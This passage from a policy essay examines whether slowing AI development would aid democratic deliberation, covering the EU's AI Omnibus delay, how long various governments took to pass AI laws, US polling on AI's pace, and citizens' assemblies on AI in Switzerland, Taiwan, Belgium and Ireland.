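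The critics' case is stronger on procedure. The Commission gathered evidence on its digital package for four weeks in the autumn of 2025 and carried out no separate impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical. Niestadt calls the consultations "quite brief". Business representatives asked for later dates, while campaign groups and citizens disputed the need for them. The Ombudsman has found maladministration in the Commission's handling of three other urgent packages, on sustainability rules, farming and migrant smuggling. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making* reports that the Commission used the urgent label to skip public consultations and impact assessments without proper justification. Those findings don't cover the AI Omnibus, but they are evidence of how the Commission speeds up lawmaking when it is in a hurry.

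In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked lawmakers to pass the postponement alone, under an accelerated procedure, and then review the substance of the Act without an imminent deadline. It warned that they would otherwise choose "urgency over quality". This is a small-scale version of the case for a pause, but the association's members would gain from the postponement even if the careful review never followed. Lawmakers separated the AI amendments from the rest of the Commission's digital package, but they decided on the dates and the substance together, in under eight months.

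#### Dates that wait for standards

The Commission had first proposed to tie the start dates to when standards or other compliance tools were ready. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* describes how the duties would have begun six months after the Commission decided that adequate tools existed, or twelve months after for AI inside regulated products. Even without such a decision, they would have begun by December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

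Small businesses supported tying the deadlines to the standards because they needed the standards to comply. Telecommunications companies wanted a longer period, a full year after the standards were in place. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology firms, preferred fixed dates. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* summarises an official opinion on the proposal, which warned that movable dates can undermine legal certainty and affect the protection of fundamental rights. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, set at the proposal's outer limits. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

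Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but under the Commission's version, finishing the standards early would have brought the protections into force early. Now the public has to wait until December 2027 even if the committees finish next month. Fixed dates also prevent companies with experts on the committees from postponing their own duties by working slowly. The outer limits in the Commission's version would have reduced the temptation to do this but not removed it.

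#### Whether anyone used the time

Eleven months after the Commission proposed the delay, the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard. They had been working since 2023, so they might have finished it at about the same time without the Omnibus. More than a year of the delay remains, and the committees could still complete the set before December 2027. But the standards bodies had already missed their April 2025 deadline, and they missed it again after it was extended to August. This is a small counterexample to the idea that time is sufficient, under conditions about as favourable to that idea as possible. Four more months may have been too few because the work was difficult or because many experts had to agree. The bodies may also have worked slowly because they faced no penalty for missing the deadline.

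The delay also has a drawback that continues after the rules begin. A high-risk system put on the market before the new date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. (Lawmakers set stricter terms for systems that public authorities use.) Every recruitment or credit-scoring tool released during the additional 16 months can therefore stay outside the high-risk rules until its maker significantly changes the design. This is Collingridge's problem of late control, caused here by the law's timetable. Nobody in Brussels seriously proposed halting new systems for the same period, which would have avoided the problem.

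### How long other governments took

Other governments have passed AI laws much faster. The table shows the number of months from the first official text of each measure to its signature or promulgation, or from a public starting point for governments that have passed no AI law.

| Measure | Started | Became law | Months | When its duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | 38 | In stages, February 2025 to August 2028 |
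| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 | From July 2026 |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | 3 | August 2023 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | May 2024 | January 2025 | 8 | January 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 9 | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 | January 2027 |
| UK bill on frontier AI | Promised July 2024 | None by September 2026 | 26 so far | – |
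| US federal law on frontier AI | Senate forums, September 2023 | None by November 2026 | 38 so far | – |

Illinois has added a third American state law on frontier AI, SB 315.

Several of the short durations leave out earlier work. Members of South Korea's National Assembly introduced a first AI bill in 2020, and it expired along with others when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The next Assembly merged 19 bills into one and passed it that December. Counted from 2020, the law took four and a half years. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice on frontier models, and their report influenced SB 53. Nearly 20 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and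 the signing of SB 53.

The measures also differ greatly in scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover a small number of very large developers and mainly require documentation and reporting. The EU's Act applies to hospitals, banks, employers and police forces in 27 countries as well as to the makers of the models. Laws this different are unlikely to take equally long, so the months in the table are weak evidence of how fast the EU could have passed a law as narrow as SB 53.

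### Whether longer lawmaking contains more deliberation

If lawmaking is slow because citizens and their representatives are exchanging reasons, the longest processes should contain the most deliberation. One respondent to the Ojanen survey wrote that democratic decisions take time because the process has to consult every group in society. The shortest and longest processes in the table fit this prediction. China's internet regulator published its draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, took comments for one month and issued the final version in July. The comments seem to have mattered, since the draft required generated content to be true and accurate, whereas the final rules ask providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. But an agency made the decision, without a vote by elected representatives. The EU's process involved far more deliberation, with a consultation, thousands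 of amendments and recorded votes.

The pattern does not hold among the democracies. The United States Congress has had as long as the EU took to pass its Act, and it did its most prominent work on AI in private. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's majority leader, organised nine "AI Insight Forums" at which senators heard from technology executives, researchers, unions and campaigners. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recall that neither the press nor the public could watch, and that the Senate released no comprehensive record. The forums led to a report that emphasised new funding for AI. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk systems and personal data failed to become law.

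Hickok and Rotenberg think secrecy contributed to this failure because, without public hearings, voters and journalists did not understand the proposals or the need to act. They are not neutral, since they wrote to Schumer in June 2023 to object to the plan. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Senators also held open hearings that year, including one where Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for regulation, but these produced no statute either, so openness alone would probably not have been enough. The forums are still a clear case of lawmakers having time, attention and access to experts, and using them in a way the public could not follow or join.

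New York legislators debated and passed the RAISE Act between March and June 2025. The bill then waited for Governor Kathy Hochul until December, while her office negotiated changes with its sponsors and companies lobbied her. Citizens could learn about this negotiation, which took two-thirds of New York's nine months, mainly from leaks and press reports. In California, legislators and witnesses argued in public over two successive bills, and the second started from the veto of the first. California's 20 months may well have included more public argument about frontier models than the EU's 39.

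How long a law takes is thus a poor guide to how much deliberation went into it. Jurisdictional disputes, translation and closed-door bargaining all lengthen the process without adding deliberation. But the shortest processes do seem to leave little time for it, as the four-week call for evidence on the Omnibus suggests. A parliament that must finish in a few months can hold hearings, but it can't easily commission research, wait for the results and then consult the public again.

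### What sets the speed

The EU's AI Act and Omnibus allow a rough comparison with the institutions held constant, because the same Commission, Parliament and Council handled both under the same legislative procedure and the same article of the EU's founding treaties. The AI Act took 38 months and the Omnibus took 8, partly because the Omnibus was a much smaller law. The parties to the Omnibus bargained seriously and disagreed sharply, but they shared a deadline of 2 August 2026, after which companies would have faced duties that almost nobody in power wanted to enforce without standards. The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026, and the negotiators reached a deal eight weeks later, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Parliament had no such deadline forcing it to settle its committee dispute over the AI Act quickly in 2021.

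The UK is the clearest example of a country that had time to legislate on frontier AI but didn't. In July 2024 its government promised to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, it had not introduced a frontier AI bill. The government has a large majority in the House of Commons, which usually allows British governments to pass the bills they want, and one of the best-staffed public bodies in the world for testing frontier AI. A halt in AI development during those years might have made a bill easier to draft, but it wouldn't have given the government a reason to introduce one.

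American states move faster than Congress partly because of how their legislatures work. California's legislature ended its 2025 session in mid-September, so the sponsor of SB 53 had to win a majority by then or wait another year. One party controlled both chambers and the governor's office. In the U.S. Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes, and a proposal can be discussed for years without anyone having to vote against it. A pause would not change these rules.

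Some of the delay comes from technical work rather than politics or institutions. The Commission and Parliament both wanted the high-risk standards, but the committees still could not deliver them on time. Detailed technical work takes a minimum amount of time that a vote can't shorten, much as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued about social processes. AI also keeps developing while this work continues. In the first round of the Ojanen survey, 81% of the experts thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the following ten years. When the panel emphasized enforcement, it mostly meant resources for the authorities, which it rated well above the technology-neutral definition of AI that the drafters had spent a great deal of effort on.

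The value of extra time therefore depends on how far along a law is. Extra time could help a lot when a standards committee or regulator has a mandate, a staff and an unfinished task, if somebody holds it to that task. A legislature that has not decided to act needs something to make it decide, such as a deadline or pressure from voters. Hickok and Rotenberg want the Senate's next majority leader to set a timetable for AI legislation and begin with public hearings. Senators could do both in January 2027, even if nobody has slowed AI development by then.

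## Whether polling majorities for slowing are considered judgments

About two in three Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. Campaigners cite such figures as proof that the public has made up its mind, but people answer a pollster in a few seconds, and a considered judgment is an opinion held after information, argument and reflection. If the public has already settled the question, Congress doesn't need a pause to learn what citizens want. Extra time is more useful if the public has hardly considered it.

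### Too fast, slower, regulated or stopped

Three large polls in 2026 asked adults about the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the latest, by AP-NORC, a joint research centre of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) covers the largest. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) reports that the third, by YouGov for *The Economist*, had 1,604 respondents.

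| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 5,119 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 1,604 | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

When YouGov asked a similar question on 9–11 May, 71% said that AI was moving too fast.

In Pew's poll, 16% said they were not sure, while nearly everyone AP-NORC interviewed chose one of its three answers. The "too fast" share is almost the same in both polls, and AP-NORC's additional responses went to the other two answers. The polls were seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the majority does not come from people who have no opinion and are guessing.

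Saying AI is developing "too fast" doesn't commit anyone to a remedy. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reported that 70% of people under 30 in the AP-NORC poll "think the technology should be slowed", but the figure appears to come from the question about pace. A respondent could find AI too fast and still oppose a slowdown because she expects Chinese companies to carry on regardless. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults in March whether AI was moving "faster than you expected", and 51% said yes, but that question measures surprise and is even further from asking about policy.

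In a March 2026 Ipsos survey, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, while 76% felt that people need to keep up with it. Both figures appear in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a list compiled by the advocacy group Public Citizen. The group concludes that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", which goes well beyond wanting it slower. When YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS in mid-September, very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)).

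Majorities for regulating AI are as large as those for slowing it, or larger. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In a May Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 77% said federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But rules need not slow AI development. A company can report its safety incidents to California, as SB 53 requires, and still train its next model on the same schedule.

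In the summer of 2025, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 adults the question closest to the proposal for a pause, which was whether they favoured a temporary pause on AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place". *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% favoured it, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. In a poll that autumn by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe.

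Respondents in those two polls judged a pause on its own. On 10–11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, instead asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. One option was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which is in effect a pause that ends when a condition is met. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. But when the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards, 66% chose the standards and 21% chose a ban. Evidently, many people who accept a halt do so because they dislike having no rules, and would prefer rules without a halt.

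Neither Verasight nor the AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between writing the rules during a pause and writing them while AI development continues, which is the choice that matters most for the argument about time. Someone who chose standards over a ban may have assumed that the standards would be ready immediately. More people might have chosen the ban if the question had mentioned that the EU took 38 months to pass its AI Act.

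### How wording and costs move the figures

A question can make support look larger by inviting agreement. In the same June survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. All three of the institute's statements about control pointed towards caution, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would have raised all three totals. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a survey that partly corrects for this. Respondents rated their support for government regulation that slows AI and, separately, their opposition to it, and the researchers reversed the second score before averaging. They also measured support for slowing and for bans on separate scales.

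Mentioning respected supporters seems to matter less than one might expect. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause and feared "profound risks to society and humanity". Support for the pause was 69%. When YouGov repeated the question in a second survey, support was lower but hardly differed between three versions of the question. It was 58% with no introduction, 61% with the case for a pause and 60% with both sides of the argument.

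Changing the alternative that a poll offers has a much larger effect. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between banning data centres locally and allowing them with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was to allow them with guardrails, 38% chose the ban, which was worded identically in both questions.

Opponents of slowing most often object that it would mean losing ground to China. In an undated survey by America's New Majority Project, 66% of Americans at first preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the figures were 50% and 33%, so limits lost about a quarter of their supporters. The prompt gave only one side's argument, so the 50% isn't an informed opinion either. But the shift shows that many people had not taken China into account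 when they first answered, or had given it little weight.

Other pollsters found majorities for caution when their questions stated a drawback. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research surveyed in April preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In a Gallup poll published in September 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep safety and security rules even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. The question reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) stated a drawback for both options, and 77% wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right even if breakthroughs came later, while 23% wanted speed even if it led to mistakes.

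Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 to choose between a careful approach that manages risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose the careful approach, which *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) presented as support for going slow. But few people would reject an option described as "careful", and AI executives who want to move fast also call themselves careful.

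Falling behind China also means different things to different people. When Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 which country was more advanced in AI, 36% named China, 12% named the United States, 18% said they were about equal and 33% were not sure (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). A voter who thinks China is already ahead may see little left to lose by slowing down, or may see a reason to hurry. Either way, she isn't weighing the loss of a lead, which is the risk politicians usually have in mind.

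Information on side issues can also change opinion. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an online experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's effects on the environment reduced support for regulating it.

### What changed after 2023

In an August 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, 72% wanted to slow down AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The Ipsos figure of 66% in March 2026 is lower, but Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a statement, so the difference isn't evidence that support fell.

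Gallup offers a better comparison because it repeated its question. In its *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share saying that AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Overall opinion therefore ended almost where it began, but the share among adults under 30 rose from 30% to 47%, so older people as a group must have become less negative. Broad caution was already common in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, when 83% agreed that AI "requires careful management". That share was 91% in 2023, according to GovAI's *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management*.

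The public's familiarity with AI has grown more clearly than its opinion has changed. Pew found that 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023 and that 44% used it in 2026, though it worded the 2026 question differently. In Gallup's polls, the share of people who considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. But these are self-ratings, and using a chatbot teaches people little about how laboratories test models or what a pause would involve. On Quinnipiac's stricter scale, 45% felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, and 19% hardly anything. Half of those who claimed a great deal of knowledge were very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. So ignorance probably doesn't explain most of the worry, although people who are already worried may read more about AI.

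How important voters say AI is depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it. In a Fox poll, 77% said regulation was urgent, but *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that 1,502 registered voters polled in September 2026 ranked AI last among 13 issues. That second poll was for a new group launched by Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who had no obvious reason to want that result. A legislator can disappoint a large majority with little political risk if hardly anyone in it votes on the issue.

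### Raw opinion and the democratic reply

The political scientist James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, calls what ordinary surveys measure "raw opinion". He contrasts it with the opinion people reach after balanced briefing and discussion, which can differ substantially from their first answers. He doesn't blame citizens for holding raw opinions. One person's view has almost no effect on policy, so it is reasonable for most people not to study AI regulation.

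Philip Converse raised a more basic doubt in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), that many people who answer a poll question may have no opinion on it. Researchers had interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and on some issues so many people switched back and forth that Converse suspected much of the sample was answering almost at random. Other researchers later found that about a third of respondents gave a view on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist.

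The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania made a similar check on AI. It surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and interviewed 1,241 of them again in June and July. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the correlations between people's answers in the two rounds, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country, 0.55 for views on building data centres nearby, and 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month. Americans' expectations about AI were thus nearly as consistent as their reports of their own behaviour, which would be unlikely if they were answering at random.

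The center published no such correlation for its question on regulation. The share saying the government had done too little was 65% in the first round and 68% in the second, a change within the margin of error, but a total can stay steady even when individuals change their answers. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% over the same months. People do seem to revise their views when a question affects them directly, and a pause on training frontier models is still remote from most people's lives.

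A stable opinion can also be unexamined. Someone may have said "too fast" every year since 2023 without hearing a good argument on the other side. When America's New Majority Project mentioned China just once, it lost a quarter of supporters, who apparently had not examined their opinion very far.

The democratic reply is that none of this disqualifies a majority. Elections count every vote whether or not the voter has studied the candidates, and the people who want AI to go faster haven't been briefed either. If only considered opinion counted, whoever organised the briefings would gain a great deal of power. A citizen also doesn't need to understand how a model works to object to bearing risks that a company chose for her. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro gave a related answer to Converse in *The Rational Public* (1992), arguing that individual mistakes largely cancel out across a population,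 leaving collective opinion steady and sensible.

The evidence on AI gives this reply considerable support. Several of the polls had sponsors with an interest in the result. For example, a coalition of artists' organisations commissioned the survey reported in Jones (2026), *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. But Pew and AP-NORC, which had no such sponsor, also found clear majorities for "too fast". In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view. In Annenberg's second round, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said that the government had regulated too little. AP-NORC found younger adults more likely to say "too fast", while the AI Policy Institute found that concern rose steeply with age. In both polls, caution was the most common view in every age group.

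Agreement across parties may not last. Democrats and Republicans differed on pace by only 5 points in YouGov's poll at the start of June, but by 22 points in AP-NORC's September poll, after President Trump had spoken against slowing. The wider gap could reflect differences between the pollsters, or partisans could be starting to follow their leaders. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on eight issues, answers were least polarised on AI regulation. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) suggests that the issue's novelty may be the reason. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to investigate why AI has not become strongly polarising in advanced democracies. The polls on pace cover only Americans, though an international pause would also bind many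 people in other countries.

Page and Shapiro's argument also doesn't cover mistakes that most people share, because averaging doesn't cancel them out. If most Americans are wrong about which country leads in AI, every poll about falling behind China includes the error. Averaging also can't supply a judgment that few individuals have made, such as how many months of delayed medicines a better law is worth.

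Polls are thus good evidence that most Americans want AI companies under more restraint than they are now, and Congress needs no further deliberation to know this. But the same polls are poor evidence for choosing a pause over immediate rules, or for any particular length of pause. Deliberation would add most on those choices, which more than three years of public argument since the first pause letter have not settled.

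### Whom the majority would trust

People agree more readily that AI should be restrained than on who should restrain it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Nearly two in ten trusted both equally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped.

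Confidence in government also depends on who is in office. Pew found that 67% of US adults in 2026 had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Over that period, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and the share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Few respondents were probably rating the government's technical capacity, such as the number of engineers a federal agency employs.

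The public also disagrees about which institution should oversee AI. When Fox asked voters in December 2025 who should do it, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A third of Annenberg's first sample could not say whether Washington or the states should lead. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, but the question did not specify which part of government.

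People can, without contradiction, want AI oversight and distrust the institutions available to provide it. But a pause would give the extra time to those same institutions, unless the plan created new ones. A voter who favours slowing AI so that "society" can decide may feel differently if she learns that, in practice, a Congress she distrusts would decide. Pollsters could test this by naming the body that would use the time and the work it would have to finish.

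## Citizens' assemblies on AI and what governments do with them

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Smaller ones are often called citizens' juries or panels. A deliberative poll is similar but has a larger sample, and researchers survey the participants before and after they deliberate. All aim to produce considered judgments, which ordinary polls don't measure.

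Citizens' assemblies are the most obvious way for the public to deliberate during a pause. Several have already discussed AI, so there is some evidence on how long they take, what they cover and whether governments act on their advice.

### From the lottery to the report

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) documents each step of an assembly held by EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, with the University of Geneva. Switzerland's Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses in the French-speaking regions. The organisers sent each person a questionnaire about AI and asked whether they could give up two weekends. Over several weeks 734 people answered, and 177 of them were willing and available to take part.

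The organisers then drew 40 people in a weighted lottery. They adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group would resemble the region in age, sex, education and political views, and drew replacements for people who declined. This corrected some of the bias among volunteers. People with a university-level education made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the final group. But the weighting could only correct for traits the organisers measured. About 2.5% of the people who received a letter volunteered, and they were probably more interested in AI than their neighbours.

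The 40 participants met on the first and third weekends of November 2025. On the first day they agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, and questioned two members of the national parliament. On the second day they heard from more experts, then named the problems they considered most important and voted on them. On the third day they narrowed eight groups of problems to five and wrote objectives for each. They spent the last day drafting proposals, debating them in full session and settling disagreements by vote, while an editor changed the wording on a large screen in front of them. The final report, with 20 proposals, is dated February 2026.

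Deliberation took four days, and the whole process, from first session to report, took less than four months. National assemblies on contested subjects take longer. Ireland's assembly on abortion met for five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017, and France's convention on climate met for seven between October 2019 and June 2020. Both still finished in less than a quarter of the time the EU took to make its AI Act.

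The last step is an official response, which an assembly's organisers can't always provide. A parliament that commissions an assembly can promise in advance to answer every recommendation, but EPFL, a university, could promise only to publicise the results. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes the assembly's report as a compass for policymakers and civil society, which leaves policymakers free to ignore it.

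### The assemblies on AI so far

| Assembly | Commissioner | People | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | Meta, with Stanford University | More than 1,000 | Online sessions | How AI chatbots should behave |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | Belgian government, for its EU presidency | 60 | Three weekends | The EU's policy on AI |
| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | Ministry of Digital Affairs | About 450 | One day online | Online scams |
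| Irish jury, 2024 | IPPOSI, a patient and research group | 24 | September to December | AI in healthcare |
| EPFL assembly, 2025 | EPFL AI Center | 40 | Four days | AI in Swiss society |

Taiwan's assembly had the clearest result. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 people from the volunteers. In March 2024 they met online in small groups to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI-generated likenesses of celebrities. Participants favoured requiring platforms to verify their advertisers' identities and to bear some liability when they failed to. In July Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that imposed similar duties.

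Four months from discussion to statute is very fast, but the assembly was only one reason for the speed. Scams were already a major political issue in Taiwan, and officials wanted to act. The assembly helped them by showing which measures the public would accept, including some that the platforms were likely to resist. It also answered to a ministry that could use its advice immediately.

An earlier Taiwanese consultation was less conclusive. It got the government to take up a dispute over Uber but didn't settle it. Pressian's *조롱만 하는 SNS?*, a Korean article on Taiwan's online consultations, recounts how about 900 people, who were volunteers and not a random sample, cast more than 30,000 votes on statements about Uber in 2015. Until then no ministry had clearly been responsible for the dispute. Officials from three ministries discussed the points of agreement with Uber and the taxi trade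 in a public meeting, and the transport ministry promised to amend its rules. But the following year legislators raised the fines for Uber's drivers, and Uber left Taiwan, later returning in partnership with car rental firms.

The Belgian panel met between February and April 2024, dates Belgium chose to fit its six-month presidency of the Council of the EU. Negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act, so the panel was too late to affect its main provisions, though it could still advise the EU on applying the Act and on later policy. A panel in 2022, when the Council and Parliament were still working out their positions, could have had far more influence at no extra cost.

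The Irish jury advised on a matter its members would encounter as patients. IPPOSI, which commissioned the jury, brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry, and can lobby the health service but not direct it. The jury's 24 members were also too few to estimate how Irish opinion divides, since one person changing sides would move the result by about four percentage points. Juries of this size are better suited to identifying people's reasons and the conditions they would set than to measuring how many people hold each view.

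AI companies have run several of the largest exercises. The political theorist Hélène Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) that in 2022 Meta consulted nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality. Meta also held forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, on topics including how long chatbots should keep data and whether they should tell users what they are. OpenAI paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, writes that it never led to anything close to what OpenAI could support.

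Anthropic went further in 2023, when it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to collect principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. The model was less biased in some areas than Anthropic's standard one. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and the model itself. A company can adopt public advice faster than a parliament can, but it can also stop asking for it at any time. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* calls such exercises "promising, but constrained".

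### What they left out

None of these assemblies decided whether companies should slow frontier AI. Most had no opportunity to, because their commissioners asked about hospitals, scams or chatbots. The EPFL assembly, which could choose its own topics, came closest. In the preamble to their report, its members wrote that AI is developing very rapidly, "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", which is the mismatch that supporters of a pause describe. The members called on politicians to act without delay but did not mention slowing AI.

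Their 20 proposals include a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI destroys jobs, a label for human-made work and a task force on cybercrime. In the preamble, they also ask for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions on their own. This is relevant to advanced AI, but it concerns how people use a system, not whether a company should train it. Yet in the survey before the assembly, 63% of the 734 respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. This concern may have faded during four days of discussion, or the participants may not have seen what Switzerland could do about it.

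The second explanation is more likely. Swiss companies don't train the most powerful models, and the introductory talk covered the history and workings of AI, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects. Citizens who hear mainly about national policy will probably write proposals about it. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they don't seem to have felt manipulated, but organisers can treat every topic on an agenda neutrally and still leave others out.

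People who study AI will not necessarily want to slow it. In the exit survey, which 39 of the 40 participants completed, respondents viewed AI more favourably on average than before, a statistically significant change. Stanford's surveys of Meta's 2023 forum found a shift in the same direction, with more participants judging AI's effect on society positive after the discussions than before. Both organisers had an interest in AI, and people can grow to like AI more while still thinking that companies develop it too fast. Still, the little evidence on deliberation about AI does not suggest that it would make the two-thirds who say "too fast" a larger or firmer majority.

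### How much of an assembly's advice becomes law

The best-known test of whether governments act on an assembly's proposals is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate. President Macron promised to send its proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. Its 150 members had to find socially fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. They submitted 149 proposals in June 2020.

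Macron immediately rejected three of the proposals, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends. Ministers and parliament then weakened many others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. A planned referendum on adding the climate to the constitution never took place because the two chambers of parliament could not agree on the wording. In the spring of 2021, the environmental news site Reporterre counted about a tenth of the proposals as adopted unchanged and more than half as dropped. The government counted many more as adopted because it included measures adopted in part. When the members met again to grade the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

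Few assemblies have had a stronger promise behind them, but the promise didn't bind the ministers and legislators who had to carry it out. The convention's advice still had a real effect, because the climate law of August 2021 contained measures that started with the convention. The citizens took about eight and a half months, and the government and parliament took another 14. At the four-month doubling rate, AI's time horizon would double between five and six times over that period, mostly after the citizens had gone home.

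Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression had no such promise. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, they recommended a regulator for digital services, an ombudsperson and more transparency about algorithmic decisions. In 2024 the government introduced a bill to create a regulator and an ombudsperson for online safety, but it lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended parliament. The same series includes warnings that online consultations can attract many people and still have no influence unless an institution has committed to using the results.

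An assembly's chances of influence seem to depend on who asked for it and what they had agreed to do. Taiwan's ministry wanted advice on a law, and a law followed. EPFL and IPPOSI had no power to legislate. France fits this pattern less well, because a president asked for the assembly and promised a great deal, but delivered only some of it.

### Ireland's proposed assembly

Ireland is a good test of whether assemblies on AI lack time or a mandate. A parliamentary committee there recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI. In June 2026, supporters were again urging the government to create one, so the recommendation alone had not produced one by then.

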